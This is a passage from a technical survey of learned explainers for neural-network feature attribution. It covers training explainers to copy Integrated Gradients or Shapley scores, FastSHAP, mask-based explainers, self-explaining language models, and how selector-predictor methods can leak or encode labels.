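Some direct methods need only two or three passes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which takes three: one forward on the input, one forward on the baseline and one backward. If many inputs share a baseline, the forward pass on the baseline needs to run only once. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional image networks, takes one forward and one backward pass. The last convolutional layer contains many coarse maps, each marking where some visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses gradients to measure how strongly each map affects the chosen class, then adds up the maps, weighting each by its effect.

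Both methods need few model passes because they compute their scores from values inside the network instead of testing the output on a series of altered inputs. The results are rougher, however. Grad-CAM's heatmap is too coarse to score individual pixels. DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, and Lundberg and Lee show that it approximates Shapley values only if we assume that the features are independent and the network is linear. For the bicycle function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the Shapley value splits the credit equally, but DeepLIFT's usual rule gives it all to the scarcer part, as IG does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to get closer to the Shapley value.

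## Training an explainer to produce attributions in one pass

A learned explainer needs explainability training before it can replace these direct methods. The training requires a target model, inputs similar to those the explainer will later see, a network to act as the explainer, and a training signal that measures how good the explainer's scores are.

Training usually adjusts only the explainer's weights, so the target model's predictions don't change. Most methods need no human labels, because the explainer learns to explain whatever the target model outputs, right or wrong. The explainer is often a copy of the target model with a new last layer. To explain an image classifier, Jethani and colleagues used the same type of network with a last layer that outputs a 14 by 14 grid of scores for each class.

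The hard part of training an explainer is finding a training signal, because people can't supply the correct attribution for each token of a film review the way they supply labels for a classifier. There are several ways to train one without correct attributions, and the choice of method affects what the explainer's scores mean.

### Copying a direct method

The most obvious solution is to run a direct method on many inputs and train the explainer to reproduce its scores. Schwarzenberg and colleagues did this for four text classifiers. They copied each classifier's layers, replaced the classification layer with one output per token position, and minimised the mean squared error

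$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat a_t - a_t\right)^2$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the explainer's score for token $t$, $a_t$ is the direct method's score, and $T$ is the number of positions, up to 512.

Anyone who can tolerate an approximation has a simpler option, which is to run the direct method with fewer steps or orders. Schwarzenberg and colleagues therefore measured how many it needed to come closer to the full-length scores than the explainer did:

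| Target model and task | Method copied | Training inputs | Needed to beat the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | IG, 20 steps | 25,000 | 6 steps |
| RoBERTa, news topics | IG, 25 steps | 108,000 | 18 steps |
| XLNet, whether one sentence contradicts another | Shapley sampling, 20 orders | about 100,000 | 11 orders |
| ELECTRA, paraphrases | Shapley sampling, 20 orders | about 50,000 | more than 19 orders |

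The explainer saves little computation for BERT, where six steps of IG take only 12 passes, but a lot for XLNet, where 11 orderings of 100 tokens take about 1,100 passes.

The ELECTRA result looks odd because 19 orders should be almost as good as 20. The likely reason is that the 20-order scores contain random noise. A separate 19-order estimate differs from those scores because both are noisy, while the explainer's output differs from them because of their noise and its own error. If the runs drew their orders independently, the explainer's error was therefore smaller than the noise in the 19-order estimate. IG has no such randomness, so an explainer that copies 20-step IG also copies any error that remains after 20 steps.

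In one positive review, IG gave little weight to "favorites" and "irritated", which look like obvious clues, and a lot to the phrase "overall pretty good". The explainer did the same, so it had learned more than a list of emotional words. In another positive review, however, the explainer gave "tormented" a strongly negative score, although IG had not highlighted the word.

The XLNet explainer gave one word's attribution the wrong sign. One sentence described a girl running, the other said that a boy "runs into a wall", and the classifier predicted a contradiction. Shapley sampling gave "running" a positive score, but the explainer gave it a negative one. Schwarzenberg and colleagues speculate that the explainer had learned a general pattern that overrode the details of this case. The people who wrote the sentence pairs sometimes produced a contradiction by swapping the verb, so a verb that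 appears in both sentences may usually be evidence against a contradiction. If this explanation is right, such errors will be most common on unusual inputs, which are often the ones people want explained.

Squared error does little to prevent an attribution from having the wrong sign, because the loss averages over all positions, including padding, and one wrong score barely changes it. The loss also doesn't enforce completeness. Schwarzenberg and colleagues tested their explainers only on texts from the same datasets as the training texts.

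*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trains a BERT-based explainer in the same way, using training scores from the most stable Shapley estimator it tested. But an explainer doesn't need accurate training scores, which take a lot of computation to produce for a whole training set.

### Copying cheap, noisy scores

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) train explainers on rough estimates that take far fewer passes. This works if the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average.

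Take the word "good" in "not very good", which had a Shapley value of 0.1. A single random order of the three words gives "good" a score of 0.3 or −0.1 (with a probability of 1/3 each) or 0.4 or −0.2 (1/6 each). All four are wrong, but their average is 0.1. If the explainer outputs $p$ and the training score $\tilde a$ is random, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \tilde a)^2\big] = \big(p - \mathbb{E}[\tilde a]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\tilde a)$$

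The explainer's output affects only the first term, so the best output is the average training score, 0.1. The variance, about 0.057 here, stays in the loss even when the explainer is exactly right.

Now suppose the training scores come from occlusion, which always gives "good" a score of −0.1. These scores have no noise, so the training loss can fall to zero, but the explainer then outputs −0.1, which is wrong as a Shapley value. More training data would not help. The training loss, high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether the scores are right.

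Covert and colleagues gave each training input only one noisy set of scores, so the explainer has to average out the noise across similar inputs. The same weights must fit many reviews in which "good" follows "not", and the errors in those reviews' scores tend to cancel. An explainer that memorised each review would reproduce the noise. Noise also slows training. For a linear explainer, they prove a bound on the remaining error that grows with the noise and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps.

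One test used an image classifier with 196 patches per image. The training scores came from KernelSHAP with as few as 512 samples per image, and the reference scores came from KernelSHAP with a million. The explainer's scores were much closer to the reference than the training scores were. Its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, about ten times as many as the training scores had used. The explainer also worked on new images. KernelSHAP has a slight bias that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Training on scores from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a substantial bias, produced a poor explainer, as the theory predicts.

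Covert and colleagues compared 2,440 KernelSHAP samples per image with 2,257 samples plus training, which took the same total computation. The explainer had the lower error for datasets of 250 to 10,000 images, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. LIME scores were harder to learn because their size varies a lot from one input to another, but the explainer still improved on the noisy scores. A user can't easily tell in advance how many samples the training scores need for a given accuracy.

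These experiments didn't include IG, but the argument should carry over to it. For the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient at one random point on the path, multiplied by the change of 2, is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 1, the exact IG score. Using the average gradient at the right-hand ends of four equal intervals always gives 0.5 instead. An explainer trained on these four fixed gradients per input should therefore learn the wrong score. With one random gradient per input, it should learn the right one, although it would need many inputs to average out the noise.

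### A loss whose optimum is the Shapley value

FastSHAP (Jethani and colleagues) trains an explainer without needing attribution scores as training targets. It uses KernelSHAP's regression as the explainer's loss, but samples feature subsets across the whole training set instead of fitting each input separately.

FastSHAP first needs a way to find $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are visible. By default, it trains a *surrogate model* that receives inputs with random features replaced by a special mask value and learns to predict the target model's output for the complete input. Many complete inputs can share the same visible features, so the surrogate's best prediction is the target's average output over those inputs. One pass through the surrogate therefore replaces an average over dozens of filled-in copies. The surrogate also avoids inputs that give a patient two conflicting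 heights, because it learns what the visible measurement implies about the hidden one.

Using a surrogate changes what the scores mean. Suppose the target model outputs the first of two height measurements and ignores the second, the two always agree, and the average height is 170 cm. For a patient who is 190 cm tall, the surrogate predicts 170 when both measurements are hidden and 190 when either is visible, so each measurement gets a Shapley value of 10. IG with the average patient as its baseline gives 20 to the first and 0 to the second. The surrogate-based scores violate the dummy axiom for the target model, since a feature that the model ignores gets half the credit. Jethani and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the scores reflect the information in each feature instead of how the model uses it. But it would mislead a developer who wants to know which feature the model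 uses. FastSHAP can also use other definitions of $v(S)$, such as replacing the hidden features with baseline values.

With the surrogate ready, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an input, a class and a random subset $S$ of the features. The subsets follow KernelSHAP's weights.
2. Run the explainer on the complete input to get raw scores $\hat a_1, \ldots, \hat a_n$.
3. Add the same amount to every score so that the total is right:

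$$a_i = \hat a_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat a_j\Big)$$

4. Run the surrogate to get $v(S)$, and compute the loss

$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)^2$$

5. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the loss.

For "not very good", the scores should add up to −0.2. Suppose the explainer outputs −0.30 for "not", 0 for "very" and 0.04 for "good". These add up to −0.26, so each score rises by 0.02, to −0.28, 0.02 and 0.06. If the random subset is "very good", the output rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when these words appear, but their scores add up to only 0.08. The loss is $(0.4 - 0.08)^2 \approx 0.10$, and the update raises the two scores. Training on this subset alone would raise them too far, but other subsets, such as "not good", lower them again. The scores that minimize the weighted loss over all subsets are the Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues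 prove that a sufficiently flexible explainer outputs exact Shapley values if it reaches the minimum of this loss, though in practice no explainer does.

A single subset gives a very noisy update, so for tabular data Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 subsets per input and paired each with its complement.

They also prove that the correction in step 3 never increases the scores' total squared error relative to the true Shapley values. In the example, the true values are −0.35, 0.05 and 0.10, and the correction lowers the total squared error from 0.0086 to 0.0074. But it makes the score for "not" less accurate, moving it from −0.30 to −0.28. It would also give a small score to a feature that had correctly received zero. And because the correction forces the scores to add up, the completeness check can no longer be used to judge their accuracy.

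On one of their tabular datasets, Jethani and colleagues repeated their comparison with direct estimators for three definitions of $v(S)$, and FastSHAP kept its advantage with each. For images, they couldn't compute true Shapley values, so they tested how well the scores ranked the patches. They removed or revealed the highest-ranked patches first and recorded how often an evaluation network still chose the original class, averaged over all amounts removed or revealed:

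| | CIFAR-10, removed (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, revealed (higher is better) | Imagenette, removed | Imagenette, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| IG | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

FastSHAP did best when patches were removed and came second to KernelSHAP when they were revealed. The evaluation network, much like the surrogate, was trained on images with hidden patches. This probably favours methods that learned from the surrogate over IG, which used the original classifier's gradients. Jethani and colleagues left out the correction in step 3 for images, so the image attributions need not add up to the change in output.

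Covert and colleagues found that FastSHAP and training on noisy KernelSHAP scores were about equally accurate given the same amount of computation. FastSHAP needs its own loss, whereas training on noisy scores uses ordinary regression and also works for attribution methods other than the Shapley value.

Researchers have since extended FastSHAP and related explainers to other kinds of model. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses FastSHAP, including the equal correction, on models that process images and text. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains a Shapley explainer for neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature at every point in a room. It trains the explainer at several grid resolutions so that one explainer can handle them all.

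### Rewarding masks that preserve or destroy the prediction

Another kind of explainer outputs a mask, with a number between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep) for each feature. The training signal comes from running the target model on the masked input. A good mask keeps enough of the input to preserve the prediction, and the hidden features alone should not be enough to recover that prediction.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), train such an explainer for image classifiers. Their loss has four parts:

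- The classifier should still recognise the right classes when it sees only the part of the image that the mask keeps.
- It should be as uncertain as possible when it sees only the rest.
- The mask should be small, though not below a minimum area.
- The mask should be smooth, with few jumps between neighbouring pixels.

Without the penalty on area, a mask that kept the whole image would be ideal, since it would preserve the prediction perfectly and hide nothing. The requirement that the hidden part be uninformative matters when the evidence is redundant. In "a fantastic, wonderful performance", keeping "fantastic" may be enough to preserve a positive prediction, so a penalty on size would remove "wonderful". But the classifier could still use "wonderful" in the hidden part, so this requirement makes the mask keep both words.

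The masks distinguish well between classes. On test photographs of cats, the classifier's average probability for "cat" was 73% for the full picture, 61% with the cat mask and 6% with the dog mask. When Stalder and colleagues trained the same explainer with an older loss, the cat mask gave 73%, but the dog mask still gave 59%. Their masks also exposed a shortcut in the classifier, since the mask for "train" included the tracks.

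Stalder and colleagues trained the explainer with the images' correct labels rather than the classifier's predictions, because their classifiers were rarely wrong on the training set. If a classifier makes many mistakes, an explainer trained this way would learn to mark evidence for the right class even where the classifier had chosen another, and they suggest that using the classifier's own predictions might then work better. The penalties on area and smoothness favour tidy shapes whether or not the classifier's evidence is tidy, so a neat outline is partly a product of the loss.

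Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Explain*, use a simpler loss that preserves the prediction and penalises the size of the mask. They describe a loss term for the hidden part of the image but leave it out of their experiments, so their masks may omit redundant evidence. Their explainer starts as a copy of the target model and needs only 1,000 training images, one per class. It then trains further on each image it explains, which tailors the mask to that image but means the explanation takes more than a single pass.

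Both methods need the target model's gradients, because the signal has to travel back through it to the explainer. Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, need only its outputs. Their explainer gives each feature a probability of being kept. Training draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the target model on each masked input, and calculates a reward:

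$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{output for the masked input}}{\text{number of features kept}}$$

A policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, then makes masks with above-average rewards more likely. The final probabilities are the attribution. An extra term in the loss ties the explainer's average score for each class to the class's predicted probability. Without this term, the explainer gave similar maps for "golden retriever" and "Siamese cat" on a picture with both animals.

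Pan and colleagues define a feature's ideal score as its average presence across all masks, with each mask weighted by its reward. But maximising the expected reward doesn't produce that average, because it puts all the probability on the single best mask. In the "not very good" example, suppose the output is the probability of "negative", which is one minus the earlier figures. The weighted average is then 0.67 for "not", 0.47 for "very" and 0.39 for "good". The best mask keeps only "not", with a reward of 0.6, so maximising the reward alone would push the scores to 1, 0 and 0. A small term that favours randomness works against this, and stopping the training early may too, but it's still unclear how to interpret a score of 0.5. The scores also can't be negative, so they can't show evidence against a prediction.

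On ImageNet photographs, Pan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked features first and measured the classifier's average accuracy, where lower is better. Their explainer scored 0.32 after training on 1.3 million images and 0.36 after training on 50,000. IG scored 0.43, and FastSHAP, also trained on 50,000 images, scored 0.46. When they masked the lowest-ranked features first, where higher is better, the version of their explainer trained on 50,000 images scored 0.69, slightly worse than FastSHAP (0.71) and IG (0.72). So with equal data, their explainer was better at finding the most important features but not the least important ones. The explainer's architecture affected its scores much less than the training data did.

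FastSHAP trains on the surrogate's outputs rather than on SHAP scores, though Shapley's rule still determines what it learns. Pan and colleagues incorrectly describe it as dependent on SHAP scores, a limit they say their own method avoids. They also left IG out of their text experiments because tokens are discrete, although IG can run on token embeddings.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains an explainer both to copy existing attributions and to match the effects of perturbing the input. It first runs up to 14 direct methods on each training input and discards near-duplicate explanations. It then rates the rest on ten measures of faithfulness (how well an attribution reflects what the target model's output depends on) and keeps only those that pass a threshold on all ten. The explainer starts by learning to copy these. Training then gradually shifts to a second loss, computed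 by hiding random sets of features, which rewards a high correlation between the total score of the hidden features and the change in the output.

Guo and colleagues compared the two losses by training the explainer with both and with each alone. On a film-review classifier, they removed words in order of importance and measured how much of the prediction remained, where lower is better. The explainer scored 0.19 with both losses, 0.19 with copying alone and 0.71 with the correlation loss alone. On a classifier of retinal scans, the corresponding scores were 0.36, 0.46 and 0.83. The correlation loss seems to improve an explainer that already works but is a poor way to train one from scratch.

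DeepFaith had the best average rank, sometimes tied with another method, on all 12 combinations of dataset and model tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten measures used for the ranking were also used to select the training scores, and the correlation loss directly optimises what several of them test. The competing methods were also weak. KernelSHAP and LIME used only 10 samples each, far too few to estimate separate scores for the patches of a photograph.

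Guo and colleagues also prove that a certain ideal explanation is best on all ten measures, but they assume that it exists. It requires one list of non-negative scores that correlates as well as possible with the changes in output, whichever sets of features are hidden. The phrase "not very good" has no such list, because hiding "not" changes the output by 0.6, while hiding both "not" and "good" changes it by only 0.2. To match this order, the score for "not" would have to be larger than the sum of the scores for "not" and "good", which is impossible if neither is negative.

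### Language models that name the inputs behind their answers

A language model can also explain its predictions in words. If it labels a message "negative", a user can ask which word mattered most. The answer may sound plausible but be false, so researchers have begun to train models to answer such questions accurately.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used occlusion to create training examples for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an open model. For each text, they replaced one word at a time with "[REDACTED]" and found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's own prediction. They then trained the model on 50,000 such examples to name that word when asked. To test an explanation, they redacted the word the model named and counted the explanation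 as faithful if the prediction changed.

On short social media posts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. The test is strict, since removing one word often isn't enough to change a prediction. Even the words found by occlusion, the method the models were trained to copy, passed only 34% and 30% of the time on a sample of the training posts, so the trained models came fairly close. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come from practice at the classification task. Results were less consistent elsewhere. On news topics, the smaller model's share fell from 25% to 20%.

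Some of the larger model's improvement from training on posts carried over to two other tasks, where the model named influential words more often, by 7 and 4 percentage points. It also became better at rewriting a text so that its own prediction would change, which it had not been trained to do. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign of a more general ability, though they tested only simple classification tasks.

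Two later papers train models on the effects of whole passages or other changes to a prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. It changes a factor in the prompt, checks whether the model's decision changes, and rewards the model for mentioning the factor if the decision changed and for leaving it out if it did not. This penalises a model that mentions every factor.

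*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether a model could report when a passage had influenced its answer, using FaithEval, a benchmark of questions with accompanying passages. An untrained model reported an influence in 98% of the cases where there was one, but also in 65% of the cases where there was not. After training on comparisons with altered prompts, these figures were 86–92% and 21–38% across three training runs. The choice of training examples mattered, since a model trained only on cases where a user had suggested an answer reported the passage's influence in just 15% of the cases where there was one. A reinforcement-learning variant did not change the untrained model's behaviour.

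Unlike a separate explainer, these models name a word or a passage instead of scoring every feature, so properties such as completeness don't apply. The network that gives the answer also writes the explanation, so it could in principle draw on the internal activations that led to the answer, whereas a separate explainer usually sees only the input. But training the target model to explain its predictions can also change them. In Doi and colleagues' results, accuracy on news topics fell from 75% to 53% for the smaller model and from 82% to 60% for the larger one after training to name influential words, although they report no significant drop in accuracy. The training words also came from the model before this training, so they may not be the ones that matter most to it afterwards.

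## Checking what a learned explainer has lost or hidden

The formulas for IG and the Shapley value guarantee that they satisfy their axioms for any input and target model. A learned explainer replaces the formula with a network that approximates it, so we have to check each axiom again. Explainers that select features instead of scoring them can also reveal the prediction through their selection while leaving out the features that led to it, a failure that none of the listed axioms covers.

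### What training does to the axioms

Most of what follows is reasoning from the definitions, not experimental results.

Completeness is the easiest axiom to restore. Suppose the target model computes $F = x_1 + x_2$ and ignores $x_3$, the baseline is all zeros and the input is $(0.4, 0.2, 0.5)$. The explainer's raw scores fall short of the required total by 0.09, and the usual correction adds 0.03 to each:

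| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Explainer, raw | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Explainer, corrected | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The correction gives $x_3$ credit although the model ignores it, which violates the dummy axiom. The explainer would usually violate the axiom without the correction too, because nothing forces a network to output exactly zero.

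Restoring completeness doesn't guarantee sensitivity either. If the input is $(0.6, 0, 0)$, only $x_1$ differs from the baseline. A very poor explainer might output $(-0.3, 0, 0)$, which the correction turns into $(0, 0.3, 0.3)$. The sum is right, but the only feature that changed scores zero. IG avoids this by multiplying by $x_i - x_i'$. With a fixed baseline, a designer could do something similar by setting the score of every unchanged feature to zero and spreading the shortfall over the rest. Completeness would then imply sensitivity, though a changed feature that the network ignores could still receive part of the shortfall.

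Linearity and symmetry hold only approximately for a learned explainer. Suppose a hospital averages two risk models and trains one explainer for each model and a third for the average. The third explainer's scores won't exactly match the average of the other two's, because each explainer makes its own errors. Averaging the first two explainers' outputs instead of training a third avoids this problem. An explainer also usually has separate weights for each column of a table, so two interchangeable columns with equal values will get similar but rarely equal scores.

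For some kinds of training, a learned explainer satisfies implementation invariance if it reaches the optimum. FastSHAP's loss depends only on the target model's outputs, so two networks that always give equal outputs have the same ideal explainer. The same is true of an explainer trained to copy IG, but not of one trained to copy DeepLIFT, whose scores can differ between equivalent networks. Real training stops short of the optimum, at a point that depends on the random seed and the data, and also on the target model's internal weights if the explainer starts as a copy of that model. Two equivalent networks can therefore get somewhat different explanations, and so can a single network if its explainer is trained twice.

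Some experiments suggest that a learned explainer's scores can satisfy completeness even when they are inaccurate. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series, such as electrocardiograms, by scoring whole regions of the signal. It uses Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for grouped features. Its learned explainer trains with FastSHAP's loss and always forces the scores to add up to the right total. This explainer runs about a thousand times faster than GRAIL's full calculation and is competitive with it on real data. On synthetic signals with little structure to learn from, its scores became less faithful when the test replaced removed regions with realistic ones, although the totals were still exactly right. Menadjiev and colleagues therefore keep the full calculation as their reference.

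### Encoding: a selection that gives away the answer

Some learned explainers select a few features instead of scoring all of them. A *selector* network takes the whole input and chooses the features. A *predictor* network then receives the chosen features, with the others masked, and predicts the label. If the predictor does well, the chosen features are supposed to be the important ones. The well-known methods L2X and INVASE train the selector and the predictor together.

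The group that later developed FastSHAP showed what can go wrong. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective that such methods maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the selector's list of ones (keep) and zeros (hide), $m(x, s)$ is the masked input, and $q_{\text{pred}}$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label $y$. The penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of selected features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

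In INVASE, the selector outputs a probability for each feature, a separate random draw decides whether to keep it, and $R(s)$ is the number of features kept. INVASE also subtracts the log-probability that another network assigns to the label from the full input. This steadies the training without changing the optimum. L2X has no penalty term. Its user fixes a limit of $k$ features, and it maximises

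$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid x \odot s)\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so hidden features become zero. Both objectives can explain a dataset's labels or, with a target model's outputs in place of the labels, that model.

The weakness is that the selector receives the whole input, so it can predict the label and pass it on through its choice of features. This is called *encoding*. For handwritten digits, the selector could keep the first pixel for every 0, the second for every 1, and so on. The predictor could then determine the digit from the position of the unmasked pixel alone.

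Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective with a penalty favours this encoding. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimum selects at most one feature per input. The choice of feature can tell the predictor which class is correct, so selecting another feature would only add to the penalty. Encoding is also possible when labels are uncertain. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and each could stand for a different list of class probabilities.

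They then tested this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a network given the whole image (97.8%). At that setting, L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor classified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy.

An independent evaluator, EVAL-X, was used to test whether the pixel itself was informative. It learns to predict the label from images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, whatever the digit. The pattern of hidden pixels therefore carries no information about the digit, so EVAL-X has to learn from the visible values. Given the pixels L2X chose, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits.

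| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X addresses this problem by training its predictor on randomly masked inputs, like EVAL-X, and training only the selector to get good predictions from few features. The predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, so the two can't develop a code. The control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation procedure but trains both networks together. The difference between 56.9% and 86.7% is therefore good evidence that the improvement comes from training the networks separately.

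The individual figures are less certain. EVAL-X trains on MNIST images with about 392 pixels visible, and almost never with just one, so its low accuracy may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs. This hardly matters for L2X, since no single pixel's value could identify a digit 96% of the time, but it could matter for INVASE and BASE-X. REAL-X also has an advantage in this test because its selector learned from a predictor trained just like the evaluator. Its accuracy still fell by seven points, which suggests that the selector had learned some quirks of its own predictor.

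A more independent comparison used chest X-rays, where the task was to tell an enlarged heart from a normal one. L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 54.0% of the time on the same selections, not much better than a coin toss. Jethani and colleagues then showed two radiologists the selections for 50 X-rays, with the methods in random order, and asked them to rank the methods by whether the selected areas were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. Radiologists can judge whether the visible area contains enough evidence for a diagnosis, even though people are poor judges of what a network used.

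Text has the same problem. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review from which the selector kept only a full stop. If the selector keeps full stops mainly in positive reviews, the predictor can learn that a full stop means "positive", even though full stops are equally common in negative reviews. They admit they picked this example for effect. They also trained a predictor on a random 10% of each text, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. But the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, so this experiment shows memorisation more than encoding.

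### Features that only steer a branch

Encoding can also be partial, and then it is much harder to notice. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are informative, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant image and then select only that image. The troponin result can be inferred from which image the predictor receives, but the explanation doesn't include troponin.

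Under the objective with a penalty, the optimal explainer leaves out every feature that only decides which other features determine the label. The experiments used three artificial datasets with 11 features, in which one feature played this role through its sign. REAL-X selected that feature every time, INVASE in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes another way to hide such a feature. Suppose a café's profit depends on different drinks on warm and cold days. If zero marks a hidden value, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns to treat zero as "warm". If warm and cold days are equally common, the selector can hide the temperature half the time without any loss of accuracy. This fits the results, in which INVASE found the steering feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

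Hide&Seek instead replaces hidden values with random draws from the data, so no fixed value can act as a signal. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, had already found that filling in hidden features with several random samples gave more reasonable selections than using a constant. Hide&Seek trains both networks together, took 5 seconds compared with 76 for REAL-X, and typically found the steering feature in every case. It is less reliable on real features. When Ellinson and colleagues attached artificial labels to highly correlated credit card data, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected in the branching tasks were irrelevant.

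They also state that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of Hide&Seek, which keeps or replaces each feature entirely and draws replacements to fit the selected values. A simple example suggests otherwise. Suppose the only feature is a coin toss and the label is its result. The selector keeps the feature when it is heads and otherwise replaces it with a fresh toss. If the predictor receives tails, the original must have been tails, because the selector never replaces heads. The predictor can therefore recover the feature's value even though the selector replaced it.

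Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive the condition that this example breaks. A selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Their own example has two binary features and a label equal to their sum:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
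| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor can tell the lines apart, so it is always right, even though it sees at most one feature and the sum depends on both.

Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that no existing method, including REAL-X, meets the condition. Their alternative reveals features in stages, selecting what to reveal next based only on the features already visible. Once revealed, a feature stays visible. A hidden value can't influence the selection because the selector hasn't received it. But the selector has to choose its first feature before receiving any of the input, and it may need several passes.

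Both Jethani and colleagues and Ellinson and colleagues credit REAL-X with avoiding leakage. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found that it can still encode. They call an explanation encoding if knowing *which* features it selected changes the probability of the label, even after we know the selected values:

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\ \text{selection} = v) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

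One experiment used images made of four patches, in which the colour of the left half decided whether the upper or the lower animal picture on the right set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always chose the animal picture that set the label and never the colour.

The two positions are compatible. REAL-X's predictor can't use a code hidden in the selection, so its selector gains nothing by choosing an arbitrary pixel. But the selector still receives the colour as input and uses it to choose the most useful patch, and a user who sees only that patch will think the colour was irrelevant. Part of the fault therefore lies in the one-patch limit, which is too small to show everything the prediction depends on. A limit of two would leave room for both the colour and the chosen patch.

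EVAL-X doesn't reliably detect this kind of encoding. In the same experiment, it scored the encoding selections above a non-encoding explanation that always showed the same patch. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for the information that the selection adds. STRIPE-X scored the non-encoding explanation above the encoding selections.

Language models that explain themselves can also encode. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence sometimes told the reader to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the model to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one was right.

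### Which designs escape encoding

What matters is whether any network can adapt to the explainer's choices, and whether the explainer has to leave features out.

| Design | Can a predictor learn a code? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a direct method's scores | No, there is no predictor | Errors in the copy or in the original scores |
| FastSHAP | No, the surrogate trains on random subsets | Errors in the surrogate or the explainer |
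| Masks tested on a fixed target model | No | Masks that exploit odd reactions to masked inputs; hidden steering features |
| REAL-X | No | Hidden steering features |
| L2X and INVASE | Yes | The selected features may be irrelevant |

FastSHAP avoids this failure because its explainer never determines what input the surrogate receives. Scoring every feature isn't enough to prevent the failure, however. Jethani and colleagues warn that an explainer that outputs a linear model's coefficients could encode the answer in them if training rewards only the linear model's predictions.

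If the target model is fixed, the explainer can't train it to read a prediction encoded in the mask, but may find a mask pattern that the model already responds to. For example, a mask shaped like an 8 might make a digit classifier predict an 8 from a blank area of the image. Penalties that favour smooth masks make this harder but don't rule it out.

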